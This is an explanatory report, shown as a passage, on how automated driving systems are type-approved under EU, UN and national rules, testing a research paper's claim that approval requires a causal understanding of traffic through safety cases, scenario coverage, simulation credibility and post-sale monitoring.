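# Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems and the Demand for a Causal Understanding of Traffic

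## How an automated vehicle is approved and what causal understanding could mean

Type approval, or homologation, is the procedure in which a public authority certifies that a type of vehicle, or one of its systems, meets the rules. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs this certificate before it can sell a car. The authority assesses the design using documents and a few samples, rather than examining every car. The manufacturer is then responsible for building each car to that design.

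An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while active. Brakes and headlamps behave much the same on a test bench as on the road, but the behaviour of an ADS depends on what other road users do, the weather, the road layout, and combinations of these that no test track can fully reproduce. An authority that approves an ADS therefore has to rely on an argument about untested situations. Some safety researchers hold that this argument must rest on knowledge of causes, such as why a wet road is dangerous, and not merely on the fact that crashes are more common in rain. In their view, a system that has learned only statistical associations does not meet the assumptions behind approval.

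### From application to certificate

Two sets of rules govern the procedure in Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) covers whole vehicles as well as their systems and parts. Under a 1958 treaty, since revised (United Nations, 2016), countries write common UN Regulations, mostly for single systems, and accept one another's approvals. The steps are similar under both.

A manufacturer starts by applying to an approval authority, the national body that grants the certificate. In the EU it may apply to only one authority in one member state, and it must declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval of the same type, so it cannot take a rejected design to a more lenient country. The application includes an information folder of data, drawings and photographs. Drawings reveal little about software, and the EU rules also give the authority and its testers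 access to whatever software and algorithms they consider necessary. They may also demand documents that let them develop an "appropriate level of understanding of the systems", including how the manufacturer developed them. The law therefore requires the assessor to understand the vehicle.

The authority usually leaves testing to a technical service, a testing organisation that it designates. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Type Approval for Automotive Systems and Components* describes this process in the United Kingdom, where the agency is both authority and technical service. Before any test, the agency and the manufacturer hold a "worst case" meeting, where they review the range of products that the approval will cover and choose what to test, so that a pass in the worst case can stand for the rest. For brakes, an engineer can often work out from first principles that the worst case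 is the heaviest version of the car, fully loaded. For an ADS, the worst case is a traffic situation, and choosing it requires a view of what makes traffic situations dangerous.

The technical service then carries out the tests, or watches the manufacturer do so, and the results are recorded in a report. Where the EU rules give a range for a test condition, the technical service may pick any value within it, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. Simulation can replace some physical tests if the manufacturer asks for it and the authority agrees.

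The authority must also make sure that the factory will keep producing what the technical service tested. Approval requires arrangements for this "conformity of production", according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* (2024). Under EU rules, the authority checks these arrangements again at least every three years, unless the rules for the particular system set another interval.

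If everything is in order, the authority issues a numbered certificate with the documents and test reports attached. However, the European Union requires an authority to refuse a type that meets every applicable requirement but still presents a serious risk to safety, and to send the other member states its reasons and evidence. To refuse an ADS that had passed its tests on these grounds, an assessor would need some idea of what could go wrong in situations the tests did not cover.

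The certificate is then valid in every other country that applies the same UN Regulation, and those countries must accept it without further testing or documentation. They can ask the first authority for the information behind its decision, but they don't have to review it. One authority's judgement can therefore give a manufacturer access to dozens of markets.

Approval applies to a fixed specification. A manufacturer that changes it has to tell the authority, which decides whether to amend the documents, extend the approval (after new tests if necessary) or ask for a new application. This matters more for an ADS than for a headlamp because manufacturers update driving software throughout a vehicle's life, and retraining a network can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

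UN Regulation No. 185, which covers ADSs in general, is not yet in force. Under it, a manufacturer will have to demonstrate, among other things, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for these rules, approved the text in June 2026, and UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected it to take effect in about a month. The treaty procedure takes longer, however. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

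### Self-certification

The United States does not use type approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards but does not certify that vehicles meet them. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA periodically tests vehicles against the standards, and manufacturers must also keep their products free of safety-related defects. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, describes type approval as "verify-but-trust" and the American system as "trust-but verify".

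For an ADS, type approval and self-certification differ in who must accept the argument about untested situations, and when. Under type approval, a manufacturer has to persuade an official before the first sale. Under self-certification, it doesn't need anyone's agreement in advance, but it answers later for a failed compliance test or a defect. The United States has no homologation, so a prerequisite to homologation, read strictly, would not apply there.

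The content of the rules may still converge. The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement under which countries draw up Global Technical Regulations, including one on ADSs. The draft published for comment in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) includes a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Once the World Forum establishes such a regulation, each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of it into national law, and a country that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

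### What the assessor has to examine

FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, reserves the term ADS for levels 3 to 5 of driving automation. SAE International, an engineers' association, and the International Organization for Standardization distinguish six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Hogan Lovells' *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses these levels, as do most legal texts. At level 1 a system controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both, while the driver supervises throughout. The European Union therefore treats level 2 systems as driver assistance. At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without that person, and a level 5 system can drive wherever a competent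 human could.

The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer designs it to drive, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Narrowing the ODD is the simplest safety measure. A system that never drives on ice does not need to be able to handle it, but it must reliably recognise when there may be ice ahead.

The internal designs of ADSs differ greatly, in ways that bear directly on causal knowledge. A modular system divides the work among separate parts that run in sequence. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. A person can read the signals between the parts, so after a collision with a pedestrian, an investigator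 can check whether the perception software had listed a pedestrian. Even in a modular system, the perception software is nearly always a trained neural network, and the prediction software often is too.

In an end-to-end system, one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, turns sensor data into a driving path. Engineers typically train it on recordings of human driving until its path matches the one the human took, and they may then refine it by trial and error in a simulator. No one has to write a rule telling the car to slow down in rain. If the network does slow down, it is because doing so was common in the recordings or was rewarded in the simulator. In mixed designs, some networks also produce readable intermediate outputs, and some manufacturers add a separate layer of fixed rules that checks the path before the car follows it.

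If an assessor asks where the system takes account of a wet road, the maker of a modular system with a hand-written planner can point to a sensor signal and a line of code, whereas the maker of an end-to-end system can point only to training data and test results. To say more, the second maker has to investigate how the trained system behaves.

### The claim

*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) is by Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, with co-authors at the supplier Bosch and the Technical University of Kaiserslautern. It starts from the way people learn to drive. A driving teacher names a danger (a wet road), explains it (less grip, so less room to manoeuvre) and gives a rule (slow down). Because learners know the reason, they can cope with situations that the lessons left out. Koopmann and colleagues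 want an ADS to benefit from the same sequence. Analysts first look for factors in traffic that are associated with greater danger, then work out the causes. From the causes they derive safety principles, which are general rules of design or driving that prevent such a factor or weaken its effect.

Koopmann and colleagues write that if designers understand the causes and build the principles into the product, "the machine inherits a causal understanding of traffic that is prerequisite to homologation". They say that purely associative implementations, such as machine learning, are prone to "inefficient and unsafe behavior", and that only causal understanding makes traffic predictable and so manageable. They cite no source for any of these claims, neither a regulation for the one about homologation nor an experiment for the one about machine learning. The rest of their paper presents a method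 for building formal causal models of hazards, which could be useful even if the claims about homologation and machine learning were wrong.

They argue for working from causes by giving an example of a rule that ignores them. Suppose an ADS always keeps five metres from other road users. This lowers the measured danger on average, but it does not help a lone car sliding on an icy bend. Whoever writes the safety case cannot use it to claim that slippery roads, as a class of danger, are under control, because the evidence shows only a better average. The rule also makes the car keep a pointless distance from parked vehicles. A principle aimed at the loss of grip itself would avoid all of these faults, provided that the analysts had the causes right.

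### Association, intervention and counterfactual

"Associative" has a fairly precise meaning here. Koopmann and colleagues build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. As an invented example of the difference, suppose two thousand cars take the same bend, half on a dry road and half on a wet one, and most drivers slow down in the wet.

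| Road | Speed | Cars | Skids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Fast | 900 | 9 |
| Dry | Slow | 100 | 0 |
| Wet | Fast | 100 | 20 |
| Wet | Slow | 900 | 72 |

Questions about association concern which things occur together in the records. Of the 1,000 fast cars, 29 skidded, and of the 1,000 slow cars, 72 did, so slow driving is associated with skidding in these data. Someone who knew only a car's speed would be right to expect more skids among the slow cars, but advising drivers to speed up to avoid skidding would be harmful.

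A question about intervention is about what would happen if somebody set the speed from outside, for instance with a limit that every car obeys in all weather. Slow cars skidded less often on both surfaces. On dry roads none of them skidded, compared with 1 in 100 fast cars, and on wet roads 8 in 100 skidded, compared with 20 in 100 fast cars. We would therefore expect about 80 skids if all 2,000 cars drove slowly and about 210 if they all drove fast. The plain comparison was misleading because the wet road was a confounder, a common cause of both the low speeds and the skids. An analyst who corrects for this relies on water affecting both the choice of speed and the grip, and on nothing else important affecting both, which the counts alone cannot show.

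A counterfactual question concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, one of the 20 cars that went fast in the wet has skidded into a barrier, and an investigator asks whether it would have stayed on the road at the lower speed. The figure of 8 in 100 is a poor answer because the skid is itself evidence about this case. The car's tyres may have been worn, or there may have been oil on the bend. The investigator has to explain how the skid happened, then change only the speed while holding the other facts of the case fixed. Koopmann and colleagues remark that people habitually reason like this after an incident and learn from it.

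A network that has learned only associations may still drive well. If its input includes the state of the road, it can accurately copy the human habit of slowing in the wet. But if it has learned to slow down only when the windscreen wipers are moving, it would go too fast on a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped.

### Who or what understands

"Causal understanding of traffic" can refer to what the manufacturer knows. Its engineers know that water and ice reduce grip, that reduced grip lengthens the braking distance, and which of these links their design has to deal with. Hazard analyses and the documented reasons for choosing each test are the evidence for this knowledge. A manufacturer can have it whatever kind of ADS it builds, including an end-to-end system.

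The phrase can also describe rules built into the vehicle. Koopmann and colleagues give the example that the ADS shall not operate when at least 10 millimetres of rain fall in an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. The rule is based on a causal account of how rain and frost produce ice and reduce grip, but the vehicle can follow it with only a rain sensor, a thermometer and two thresholds. These don't enable it to answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals, and it will obey the rule even on a well-salted road where no ice has formed.

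The phrase can also describe the trained network itself. The network would then contain a representation of grip that responds to water, ice and worn tyres roughly as grip does, and that governs the speed the network selects. To find out whether it does, an assessor would have to experiment on the system, by changing one feature of a scene at a time or by examining the network's internal workings. A network might have such a representation without its manufacturer knowing, and engineers who understand ice well can still train a network that has only learned to follow the car in front.

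Koopmann and colleagues' statement about inheritance refers most naturally to rules in the vehicle that come from its designers' knowledge. Their remark about machine learning is about the network. Together, the two passages make a legal claim, a claim about transfer and a claim about necessity, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The legal claim is that approval requires causal understanding. The rules can settle this, but only once it is clear whether the manufacturer or the vehicle's network must have that understanding. Requiring manufacturers to show that a network represents causes would be far more demanding than requiring them to identify the causes of hazards themselves. The United Nations treaty of 1958 asks for technical requirements that are performance oriented "wherever appropriate and not design-restrictive", which fits demands on a vehicle's behaviour better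 than demands on its internal architecture. The paper's closest thing to an official source is a German ethics commission of 2017, which Koopmann and colleagues quote at the end. The commission held that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless it promises less harm than human driving. Koopmann and colleagues read this as a causal demand because it compares the harm with an ADS on the roads to the harm there would have been without it. That is a fair reading, but the comparison concerns the effect of introducing the system, and someone could establish that effect without understanding causes within traffic, such as why wet roads are slippery.

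The transfer claim is that the machine inherits what its designers know. This is nearly true by definition if "understanding" means rules in the vehicle, because building in a rule transfers it. If "understanding" means a representation in the network, the claim is empirical and much less certain. A rule added alongside a network changes what the car does but not what the network has learned. In an end-to-end system, designers have to supply their knowledge through the choice of training data, the rewards in the simulator or an external checking layer.

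The necessity claim is that an ADS cannot be safe without causal understanding. It is the strongest of the three claims, and a single system that drove safely without such understanding would refute it, though it might be hard to show both that the system was safe and that it lacked causal understanding. One argument for the claim is that records of past driving are a poor guide to what happens when conditions change, and an ADS will meet conditions that its training data did not contain. Whether the claim holds also depends on which systems count as "purely associative". For example, a network that learns by trial and error in a simulator sets its own speed thousands of times and receives the simulated consequences, so its training data already contain the results of interventions.

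## What the UN and EU rules require a manufacturer to show

Koopmann and colleagues claim that homologation presupposes causal understanding but cite no regulation to support this, so whether they are right depends on what the rules contain. Three texts matter most. UN Regulation No. 185 will govern the approval of ADSs in countries that apply it under the 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is its counterpart under the 1998 agreement. The European Union has its own rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, most recently amended by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

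The World Forum adopted Regulation No. 185 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects and summarises UN working papers on vehicles. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a guide from the testing software company Foretellix, gives January 2027 as the effective date. Under the UN's notice to governments, the regulation takes effect on 30 January unless too many parties object. A country that doesn't object can still declare that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

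The EU rules already apply, but to fewer vehicles. They cover fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or between fixed end points, and cars that park themselves (automated valet parking). Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to sell these vehicles under a small-series scheme, with up to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The 2026 amendment, in force since 24 March, adds detailed requirements for valet parking as a step towards lifting that limit.

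The UN texts rely less on fixed tests than a braking regulation does. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer must show that its ADS matches or exceeds the safety of a competent and careful human driver, but the texts prescribe no test procedure for showing this (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers therefore largely have to work out for themselves what could go wrong.

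### Safety management

A safety management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities through which a company finds, assesses and controls risks. UN News reports that the new UN rules require an audited system that covers the whole life of an ADS. EU law also requires a safety management system, and it defines the life cycle as the period from design to decommissioning.

The auditor examines the organisation rather than the car, and might ask who decides whether a newly discovered hazard is acceptable, or what happens when a test driver reports that the car braked for a shadow. Good answers show that the manufacturer has a way of learning about hazards, but not that it has found the cause of any particular hazard.

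If a manufacturer buys its ADS from another company, the supplier has much of the knowledge about hazards. The 2026 EU amendment requires the manufacturer to make arrangements with every organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy the ADS, so that the manufacturer's safety management covers their work. These arrangements may be contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system.

The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also examined whether an authority could approve an ADS as a separate technical unit, which would spare the supplier from repeating the assessment for each vehicle type. In a paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they warn that companies might withhold information and that it could be unclear who is legally responsible. The company that sells the car might then understand its hazards less well than the company that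 made the driving system.

The UN text also has provisions on the competence of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these applied to authorities that merely receive another country's approval, the British representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A country may therefore have to accept an ADS that its own officials are not qualified to assess.

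### Description of the system

For EU approval, the manufacturer completes an information document about the ADS. The document describes the ODD, functions, sensors, control units, maps, and the layout of the hardware and software. It must also include a "general explanation of the main design provisions built into the ADS" for safe operation during faults, under operational disturbances such as fog or low sun, and in conditions that exceed the ODD.

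Suppose heavy rain weakens the signals returning to a car's lidar. The manufacturer could explain that the ADS then detects obstacles later, so it lowers its maximum speed to be able to stop in time. Much like a driving teacher, the manufacturer would be explaining what causes a hazard and giving a rule that follows from it. The explanation concerns a measure that engineers have built into the vehicle.

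The form also has an entry for how the manufacturer determined the "realization of ADS logic". The maker of a hand-written planner can answer with a specification and a description of the code. The maker of an end-to-end system would naturally describe the training data and procedure, and the software architecture diagram may contain only a few boxes. Neither entry requires the manufacturer to find out which features of a scene the network responds to.

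The definition of a vehicle type also depends on a judgement about causes. Vehicles of one type must not differ in essential features, including those that "significantly influence" the performance of the ADS. If a manufacturer moves a camera to fit a new body shape, someone has to judge whether the move significantly affects what the system can detect. If it does, the new version is a different type.

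### Hazards and scenarios

EU law classifies hazards by their source. Functional safety concerns hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour", such as a steering motor that stops working. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise without a system fault. The European Commission lists three sources of these: disturbances in the surroundings, reasonably foreseeable misuse or error by occupants and other road users, and functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the system's specification or performance, such as a tendency to miss certain objects.

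A manufacturer cannot apply these categories without investigating causes. Suppose a test car fails to brake for a cyclist at dusk. If the camera has broken, the case belongs to functional safety, and a second camera might solve the problem. If the camera works but the perception software recognises cyclists poorly in low light, the case belongs to operational safety, and the manufacturer might retrain the software or restrict driving at dusk. The manufacturer cannot tell which explanation is right from a record that the car failed to brake.

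However, to use these categories, a manufacturer only has to identify the kind of cause. It can classify the missed cyclist under operational safety without knowing how much dusk raises the chance of a miss, or whether the difficulty comes from the light or the dark clothing cyclists wear at that time of year.

The manufacturer then has to turn hazards into test scenarios. Both the EU and the UN rules distinguish nominal, critical and failure scenarios. In the EU definitions, nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations in which nothing critical happens. Critical scenarios include edge cases, such as unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", and conditions such as heavy rain or glare that can expose the system's weaknesses. Failure scenarios involve the breakdown of a component.

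Under the UN requirements that Foretellix quotes, a manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, using data-driven, knowledge-driven and stochastic methods. Data-driven methods extract scenarios from recordings of traffic. In knowledge-driven methods, experts reason about what could go wrong, for example that a parked van could hide a child. Stochastic methods draw values such as speeds and distances at random. Causal knowledge is most useful in the knowledge-driven methods, because experts can use it to construct dangerous situations that appear in no recording.

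The rules repeatedly use the word "foreseeable". Foreseeing a danger does not always require knowing its causes. An insurer can foresee more crashes on rainy days from its claims records alone. But records help little with situations that have rarely or never occurred, such as a new type of reflective road sign dazzling a camera. To foresee that danger, an engineer needs to know how the camera responds to bright light. The EU definition of critical scenarios includes very improbable conditions, which a manufacturer would have difficulty covering if it relied only on past frequencies.

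The UN drafters have already listed some foreseeable behaviour. An annex to the draft regulation describes the behaviour of animals as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed also including animals in the definition of other road users. Some other experts questioned whether an ADS should have to respond to insects, for instance, and the group postponed the decision.

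The manufacturer also has to show that its scenarios cover the ODD. Regulation No. 185 requires it to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to decide whether coverage is reasonable. Suppose engineers divide an ODD by four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five road layouts and six manoeuvres by other road users. This gives 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360 combinations. If they test 342 of them, they have covered 95%.

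Suppose they then discover that faded lane markings confuse the system. Adding the condition of the markings (clear or faded) as a factor doubles the number of combinations to 720. If all the earlier tests used roads with clear markings, coverage falls to 47.5%, although neither the car nor the tests have changed. The usefulness of a coverage figure therefore depends on which factors are listed, and choosing them requires understanding what affects the system.

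### The safety case

Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case, in which the manufacturer connects this evidence to its safety claims. Under the Global Technical Regulation, a designated assessor may review it instead, depending on the country. Assessors must examine whether the tests are suitable evidence for the claims, "in particular in terms of coverage, consistency, and relevance". Foretellix also quotes a provision that makes reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions a criterion for a robust safety case, and concludes that an authority can reject a case with insufficient coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement, but the wording it quotes supports its conclusion.

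Some of the wording gives assessors little guidance. That provision refers to the "intended area of operation", and a British paper of October 2026 lists "area of operation" among the undefined terms that drafters still need to address. GlobalAutoRegs reports that another British paper identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessment. For those requirements, the regulation does not specify how an assessor should check whether a manufacturer has complied.

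The UN working party on automated vehicles is preparing guidance to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. The first official version, GRVA/2026/24, reflects the May 2026 draft, and experts settled nearly 60 requests for changes in July. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a revised version could be adopted in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 may therefore apply for about two months before the guidance is final. The guidance covers defining the ODD, structuring a safety case and judging simulations, and it will let manufacturers choose how to compare their system with a careful driver.

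The safety case must also address the difference between lowering average risk and controlling a particular danger. EU law defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Taken alone, this definition might allow the five-metre rule that Koopmann and colleagues criticise, because the rule lowers average risk.

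The EU regulation's introductory text also calls for documentation that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios", and for criteria to judge whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant hazards. If icy bends fall within the ODD, an assessor can ask how the system handles them, whatever its average performance. This supports Koopmann and colleagues' view that a safety case should deal with classes of danger, but it doesn't establish that the manufacturer must use their formal method.

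### Tests and simulation

Evidence under the UN rules comes from simulation, test tracks and real traffic. The assessor considers their combined coverage, so a manufacturer can simulate a situation that would be too dangerous to create on a public road. The UN texts also provide for confirmatory testing, in which the assessor runs its own tests to check the manufacturer's evidence.

The EU requirements for automated valet parking give the approval authority considerable control over testing. The European Commission lists basic scenarios, and the manufacturer selects those relevant to its ODD. The authority then sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios within the ODD. The system may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel.

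In one of these tests, the tester places an object on the car's intended path. The car has to stop before reaching the object and continue once the tester removes it. The regulation lists eight positions for the object, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The authority may add further conditions.

This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because the tester changes the scene from outside instead of waiting for an obstacle to appear. If nothing else changes, the car's response shows that the object affects its behaviour, but not which property of the object matters. For example, a car that reacts only to the object's shadow could also pass. The tester would have to vary the lighting to rule this out.

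The manufacturer also has some influence over the test because it specifies the object used. The regulation calls this the "smallest relevant object" and defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The test can confirm that the system detects what the manufacturer says it can, but it is up to the authority to judge whether that object is small enough for a car park where toddlers might be present.

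A manufacturer that uses simulation must show that it represents the real world well enough. The UN rules set credibility criteria for virtual testing tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, submitted shortly before the June vote, also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that together simulate the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic. For example, a manufacturer might have checked its tyre model only on dry and wet asphalt, a limitation that would make simulated driving on ice weak evidence.

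A simulator can reproduce recorded traffic accurately and still make wrong predictions about safety. In the previous section's invented example of the bend, slow cars skidded more often than fast ones because most drivers slowed down on the wet road. A simulator fitted only to the totals for fast and slow cars would match the records exactly, but it would wrongly predict that making everyone slow down would increase skids.

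An assessor who compared simulated traffic with recorded traffic would miss this error. To find it, testers would have to set the speed themselves on a wet track and compare the result with the simulator's prediction. A simulator that correctly predicts the effects of such choices is a causal model, even if its makers don't call it one. The demand for credible simulation may therefore be a manufacturer's strongest practical reason to model causes correctly.

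The United Kingdom and the European Commission have proposed extending the approach of Regulation No. 185 to virtual tests under other UN Regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a workshop on the proposal had not yet agreed on what levels of credibility to require, how to treat uncertainty and safety margins, or what qualifications authorities need.

### Monitoring after sale

The manufacturer's duties continue once the vehicles are on the road. Under EU law, it must gather evidence about safety (in-service monitoring) and pass data to the authority (in-service reporting). Monitoring can reveal unforeseen hazards and show whether the assumptions in the safety case were right.

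A manufacturer can detect a problem without knowing its cause. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on indicators that might warn of danger before a crash. The researchers tested how well simple measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, using data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

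Time to collision is the time left before an impact if the speeds stay the same. A car 30 metres from a stationary obstacle and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds on any surface. But the distance it needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. The car needs about 7 metres if it can brake at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, but 50 metres if it can manage only 1 metre per second squared on ice, so on ice it hits the obstacle. Time to collision can be a useful alarm across a whole fleet even though it ignores grip, but an engineer who wants to prevent the crash on ice must account for grip.

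The European Commission has proposed amendments that would explicitly link monitoring findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. Correcting a problem requires more causal knowledge than detecting it. If cars in a fleet start following others too closely after a software update, the manufacturer has to find out whether the update changed how the cars measure distance, how they choose their speed or something else before it can be confident that a repair will work.

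The guidance drafters also faced a question about causes in July 2026, when they discussed what manufacturers should report if an ADS fails to bring the vehicle to a safe state. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they removed text about where the vehicle stopped and postponed the cases in which the chosen location could have contributed to a collision. For example, a car that stops as designed just after a blind bend might still contribute to a crash.

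### Machine learning and end-to-end systems

None of the 35 definitions in the 2022 EU regulation concerns artificial intelligence or machine learning. The UN drafters included a statement on artificial intelligence in their work on the new rules. In December 2025, the associations of vehicle manufacturers (OICA) and European automotive suppliers (CLEPA) submitted a paper, ADS-17-14, to clarify that statement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) links the paper to the draft Global Technical Regulation. The subject therefore came up before adoption, but most of the detailed work on it is taking place outside the two regulations.

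The World Forum adopted considerations on artificial intelligence in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), they recommend that software updates not significantly modify certified functions without those functions being recertified. Retraining a neural network could accidentally cause such a change.

A separate informal group on artificial intelligence is writing a reference document for the whole vehicle sector. The proposal to establish the group, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, explains that it was needed because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which artificial intelligence performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". The general EU approval rules provide a right to inspect algorithms,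 but this is of limited use to an assessor who doesn't know what to look for in a trained network.

The group's April 2026 draft defines AI-based systems as connectionist systems, such as neural networks, trained with machine-learning algorithms. It lists perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end driving among their uses, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The group has also catalogued 23 risks across the life of such systems. Those GlobalAutoRegs names include black-box behaviour, where people cannot see how a system reaches its outputs, and distribution shift, where conditions on the road differ from those in the training data. Both are close to the concerns of Koopmann and colleagues. The group plans to submit its reference document to the World Forum in June 2027, so manufacturers applying early that year will not have the finished version.

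In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different way to fill the gap. Manufacturers would adopt an AI management system, an additional set of organisational procedures for data, model development, testing and changes. This would avoid product-specific AI test procedures and the re-approval of model updates. It would suit manufacturers that retrain their networks often, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 recommendation on updates. An organisation can also follow good procedures and still produce a network that relies on the wrong feature of a scene.

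Japan raised the question of end-to-end systems directly in a paper of October 2026. The paper mentions benefits such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It also lists concerns that it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find root causes after an accident. Japan proposes that experts first identify the issues, then discuss them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally consider amendments to the rules.

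According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for the next phase of the UN rules has end-to-end systems on its agenda and meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its terms of reference call for draft proposals by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the group must decide by consensus and that its proposals must be performance based and technology neutral.

Technology neutrality would make it hard to require that a neural network contain a particular representation of grip or visibility. Requiring manufacturers to be able to reproduce a failure and identify its cause would be easier to justify, since this could apply to every ADS. Meeting this requirement would still be harder for a manufacturer of an end-to-end system than for one whose software produces a readable signal at each step.

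### Whose understanding the rules require

The legal claim is strongest if causal understanding means the manufacturer's own knowledge. A manufacturer that knew only which conditions accompany crashes could not properly sort hazards by their origin or explain the measures against them. However, this knowledge can be qualitative. An engineer who explains that glare hides pedestrians from a camera, and that a second type of sensor compensates, has given a causal explanation without drawing a graph or estimating the size of the effect. The EU form and the UN provisions on scenarios allow the formal models that Koopmann and colleagues propose, but don't require them.

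The case is weaker if causal understanding means rules built into the vehicle. The EU form is written on the assumption that designers have built in provisions for disturbances, and a lower maximum speed in heavy rain would be such a rule. But a manufacturer could instead add a sensor or exclude heavy rain from the ODD. The manufacturer would have a causal reason for either choice, but the vehicle might only need to recognise when it is raining too hard to continue.

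The rules give little support to the claim that a trained network must itself represent causes. On the EU form, the manufacturer has to explain how it arrived at the system's logic, and the UN provisions on coverage concern the situations in which it tests the system and how the system performs in them. Japan's proposal to discuss possible requirements for end-to-end systems also suggests that Regulation No. 185 contains no special requirement of this kind for them. A manufacturer may therefore seek approval for a network whose internal workings it cannot explain, provided that it can explain the hazards and produce convincing evidence of how the vehicle behaves when it meets them.

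## How national authorities differ in what they ask

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, and the Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into law. For now, national rules often determine what a manufacturer must explain about the hazards of its system, to whom, and whether it must do so before the cars are on the road. Germany, Japan and China examine the system before deployment. The United Kingdom has passed a law to do the same but is still working out the details. The US federal government mostly acts after deployment, although California asks for a safety case beforehand.

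### Germany

Manufacturers in Germany can use either the EU rules or a national route. In July 2021 an amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed level 4 vehicles to drive without a driver in defined areas, and a 2022 ordinance sets out the procedure. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) grants an operating permit for the vehicle. The authority responsible under state law then approves the area where it will drive. While the vehicle is in use, a human supervisor must be able to switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes.

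The manufacturer must give the KBA a risk assessment, a description of the system, an operating manual and evidence that the electronics are protected against attack. It also makes a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the Act's technical requirements. The risk assessment must set out what could go wrong, and the KBA can question it before granting the permit.

One technical requirement is that if the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age. In causal terms, changing only a pedestrian's age must not change the car's path. The maker of a hand-written planner can show that age is not among its inputs. This is harder with an end-to-end system, because camera images contain clues to age and the network may have learned to respond to them.

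In November 2022, the KBA approved a level 4 parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for one garage at Stuttgart airport. The driver gets out, and the car drives itself to a space. Sensors in the building monitor the lane and signal the car when to stop, so the system faces far fewer hazards than a car on a public street. In their announcement, the companies described how the system works but not the hazard analysis behind the approval.

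### Japan

Japan brought automated driving equipment under its vehicle safety standards in 2020. The transport ministry examines the equipment and sets the conditions in which it may operate, such as roads, speeds and weather. Since April 2023, the operator of a level 4 service has also needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The operator submits an operating plan and must appoint someone to supervise the vehicles.

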